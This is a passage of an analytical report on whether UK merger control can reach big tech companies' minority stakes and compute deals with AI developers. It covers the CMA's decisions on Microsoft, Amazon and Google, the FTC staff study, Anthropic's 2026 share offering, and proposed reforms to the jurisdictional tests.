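The judgment treats any generative AI product that Google does not own as a third-party product, and any company that provides one in the United States as a competitor of Google. Claude appears to qualify as a third-party product, even though Google holds a minority stake in Anthropic. Google therefore cannot pay phone makers to leave Claude off their devices, and Anthropic could apply for access to Google's search data if it met the security conditions and showed that it planned to compete with Google in search.

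## How far merger control reaches minority stakes and compute deals

The CMA lacked jurisdiction over the Mistral, Amazon and Google partnerships for different reasons, and in each case it left a different part of the jurisdictional test undecided.

| | Microsoft–Mistral | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Under 1% if the bonds converted | $4 billion in convertible notes, percentage not published | Minority stake, percentage not published |
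| Votes | None before conversion | None | None |
| Compute | Modest share of Mistral's supply | Primary cloud provider for certain workloads | Another supplier, share not published |
| Step failed | Material influence | Size | Material influence |
| Step left open | Size | Material influence | Share of supply |

Two other cases, both involving Microsoft, help show the limits of merger control. In one, the CMA had jurisdiction even though Microsoft did not buy the company. In the other, the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence, but it was years too late to review the deal.

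### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, the American developer of the chatbot Pi, including Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft also obtained a licence to Inflection's intellectual property, but Inflection remained a separate company.

The Enterprise Act covers part of a business as well as a whole one. The CMA reasoned that Inflection's core team and its know-how, together with access to its intellectual property, were part of a business, and that Microsoft had gained control of that part. This made the deal a relevant merger situation, so the CMA went on to consider competition. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits to chatbots and had not built a lasting user base, and competitors did not regard Inflection as much of a threat.

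Merger control can apply to a deal in which the buyer acquires no shares, if enough of the business moves to the buyer. In a compute-for-equity deal, the staff and models stay with the developer, so the CMA can review the deal only if the investor gains influence over the developer's policy.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is a closer comparison for the Amazon and Google investments. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and more than $13 billion in total, which made it OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft had few formal governance rights and could not appoint a director, but its commercial rights were much stronger. It was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute until January 2025, and it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property.

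Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and the CMA agreed. This supports the view that a cloud company can have material influence without votes on strategy or a seat on the board. The precedent is imperfect, because Microsoft's concession meant the CMA did not have to work out where the threshold lay, and because Microsoft had a right in 2019, which it never used, to appoint a director to the nonprofit that governed OpenAI.

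The CMA focused on whether Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control. It opened its investigation in December 2023, shortly after the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later. During those four days, Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events." The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign.

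The day-to-day relationship provided stronger evidence of influence. Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding new investors and pursuing deals with third parties. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but not de facto control, because it could not determine OpenAI's policy.

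The timing of the CMA's decision may have affected the outcome. In January 2025, about six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could get new compute elsewhere if Microsoft did not take up a right of first refusal. The CMA gave this change particular weight because it reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. The CMA assessed the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and did not say whether the same evidence would have shown de facto control a year earlier.

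### How early influence can put later growth out of reach

The CMA could no longer review Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Its mergers intelligence staff had not thought it worth investigating, because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note in February 2023, after investing another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

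The CMA accepts that material influence covers a wide range, from an investor whose views carry some weight to one that falls just short of deciding policy. Only a move to the next level of control counts as a new merger, so an investor can go from the bottom of that range to the top without the CMA being able to review the change. In OpenAI's case, Microsoft took the only reviewable step more than three years before ChatGPT existed, with less than 8% of the money it eventually invested.

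As a result, a company under investigation may be better off admitting to old influence than denying it. Microsoft's concession was probably accurate, and the CMA had already taken the same view in its Inflection decision. But the concession meant that the CMA could act only if it found de facto control, which is much harder to show. OpenAI had initially told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence.

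The gap exists because an investor could face a new review with each funding round or contract renewal if every increase in influence counted as a merger. But the present rule works badly if a developer has almost no UK sales when an investor gains influence and becomes a major company a few years later.

The CMA wrote that its lack of jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise from its operation." It had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software, but it never had to decide whether that concern was justified.

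### What the FTC staff found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, used its power to demand information from companies when it studied the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. It did not have to decide whether they were mergers. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025.

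The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. They also had consultation, control and exclusivity rights, which varied by partnership. The developers had committed to spending a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, so that money would return to the investor as sales. The partners also shared resources and information, and a cloud company could learn sensitive technical and business details unavailable to its competitors.

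The staff thought that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, and could raise the cost of switching to another cloud provider. They described these as possible effects and did not find that any company had broken the law. The study is useful for the British cases because it covers the same partnerships and confirms that spending commitments and access to information were common in such deals.

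### Anthropic's investors in November 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its filings for the offering contain the kind of figures that the CMA had removed from its 2024 decisions, although Anthropic was much larger by then. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes the size of the stakes and contracts from the final prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary version filed in October, sets out the voting structure.

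| Source of influence | Position in the 2024 decisions | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Non-voting, percentages not published | Non-voting: Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% |
| Board | Google could not appoint a director, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected some | The trust elects a majority |
| Compute | Non-exclusive, amounts not published | Minimum commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $121.3 billion to Google |
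| Distribution | Non-exclusive | Cloud marketplaces bring in about 44% of revenue |
| Funding | A range of investors | $81.3 billion share offering and $26 billion private placement |

Amazon still holds convertible notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if they all converted, but they can convert only while its stake is no more than 12%. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the offering, which implies that it could have. The cap is therefore a weak guarantee against a larger stake. Conversion would increase Amazon's financial interest, but its existing shares are all non-voting, and the notes that the CMA examined in 2024 could convert only into non-voting shares.

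Neither Amazon nor Google could control Anthropic through votes. Anthropic's seven founders hold, through a company they set up, one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic states that the non-voting shares will generally gain votes if their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Even someone who bought all of Amazon's and Google's shares could not outvote the founders.

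The offering also made Anthropic less dependent on either company for money. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon and Google have invested roughly $51 billion between them, including $10 billion from Google in the private placement. The public offering alone raised more than that, although some of the proceeds went to existing shareholders who sold shares. The CMA's 2024 point about Anthropic's range of investors is now much stronger.

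Compute is a different matter. The two minimum commitments add up to more than twice as much as the offering and the placement together:

$110 billion + $121.3 billion = $231.3 billion

$81.3 billion + $26 billion = $107.3 billion

Anthropic must pay these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon commitment averages $11 billion a year over ten years from May 2026, and the Google commitment averages about $16.5 billion a year over a little over seven years from April 2026. Because Google's average annual minimum is higher, it would be harder now than in 2024 to treat Google as the less important supplier.

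A long contract may weaken the supplier's leverage if it obliges the supplier to deliver capacity that the developer could not otherwise be sure of getting. But Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested." If they can do that without breaking the contract, Anthropic has a reason to keep them happy.

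Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic also disclosed that the cloud companies can see some of its prices and commercial terms. Sales on this scale could create the kind of dependency the CMA looks for, but the 44% is split among three competing companies. If one of them stopped selling Claude, some of its customers could buy it from another cloud company or directly from Anthropic.

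Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's study when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

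These statements carry limited weight in UK merger law. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later shareholder claims, so Anthropic's warning is not an admission that anyone influences its policy. Amazon could also have a conflict of interest without having any say in Anthropic's policy. It might favour its own Nova models over Claude, or learn something useful from Anthropic's prices. That could harm competition, but would not be enough to bring the partnership within merger control.

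On the public evidence, de facto control by either company looks very unlikely. Material influence is more plausible than it was in 2024, because the compute commitments and marketplace sales are so large, but the evidence does not establish it. The prospectus figures omit the most important number, each supplier's share of Anthropic's total compute. It would also matter whether Amazon and Google still have their rights to consult management.

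### Whether the CMA could look again

The share offering did not by itself reopen either decision. The CMA would need a new change of control to review either investment again, and Amazon and Google start from different positions.

If later contracts gave Google the material influence that it lacked in 2024, the CMA could review the change. Amazon's position is less certain because the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. If it had none, new contracts could create a reviewable merger. If it already had material influence, only a move to de facto control would count, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon might then be better off arguing that it already had influence in 2024, although it told the CMA the opposite at the time.

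The CMA may also be out of time. If the compute commitments that began in April and May 2026 conferred influence, and their main terms were public by then, the ordinary four-month limit passed in September. The Enterprise Act lets the CMA treat a series of transactions within two years as one event occurring on the date of the last. Google's November share purchase might therefore extend the period, but only if the CMA could show that it was part of the same move towards influence. Size would probably be less of an obstacle than in 2024, because of the hybrid test that Parliament added from 2025.

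### Plans to define the tests more closely

The UK government has proposed making both disputed parts of the test more precise. Its consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, ran from 20 January to 31 March 2026. Under the proposals, the law would contain a closed list of factors for deciding whether an investor has material influence or de facto control, and another of ways to measure shares of supply.

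The second change would limit the CMA to the measures that the Enterprise Act already names. The CMA could no longer count patents, for example, as it did when Roche bought Spark Therapeutics. The change would not have affected the Amazon case, where the CMA found no basis for a 25% share even though it was free to choose other measures.

The proposed factors for material influence would include "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", a category that the law firm Macfarlanes called extremely expansive. The firm concluded that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI partnership inquiries. Access to confidential strategic information would be a new factor. It could strengthen a case against a cloud investor, since FTC staff had found that such investors receive sensitive information. Macfarlanes objected that many passive investors want such information without trying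 to influence the board.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* explains that the government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, before responding to the consultation. The government was still analysing the responses at the end of October. Keir Starmer's government, which ran the consultation, had left office by then, so its successor has to settle the details. The bill does not appear to have been introduced in Parliament by early December 2026, and the existing open-ended tests still apply.

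Investors want certainty because notification is voluntary in the UK, so they have to judge for themselves whether the CMA might claim jurisdiction. A wrong guess can lead to an investigation after they have paid. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) describes how hard it is to rule out jurisdiction, even for a minority investor that believes it has no meaningful influence. Many other countries require "decisive influence", a higher threshold than the UK's. UK Private Capital, which represents investors, called the list for the share of supply test an improvement but wanted the government to adopt a test based on market share instead.

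The argument for flexibility is that these deals change quickly. Microsoft hired Inflection's team without buying the company, and it renegotiated its contract with OpenAI while the CMA was investigating. The CMA saw no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, so it had to consider how the companies dealt with each other in practice. Precise rules would also make it easier for companies to design deals that fall just outside them.

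The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, its response to the government, supported both proposed lists and asked for no additions, because they matched the aims of its current practice. Slaughter and May's *Response to DBT consultation on refining the UK competition regime* likewise treated the changes as merely codifying that practice. If this is right, the lists would leave the CMA with most of its flexibility and give investors little added certainty, since a list of relevant factors does not show how much dependence is too much.
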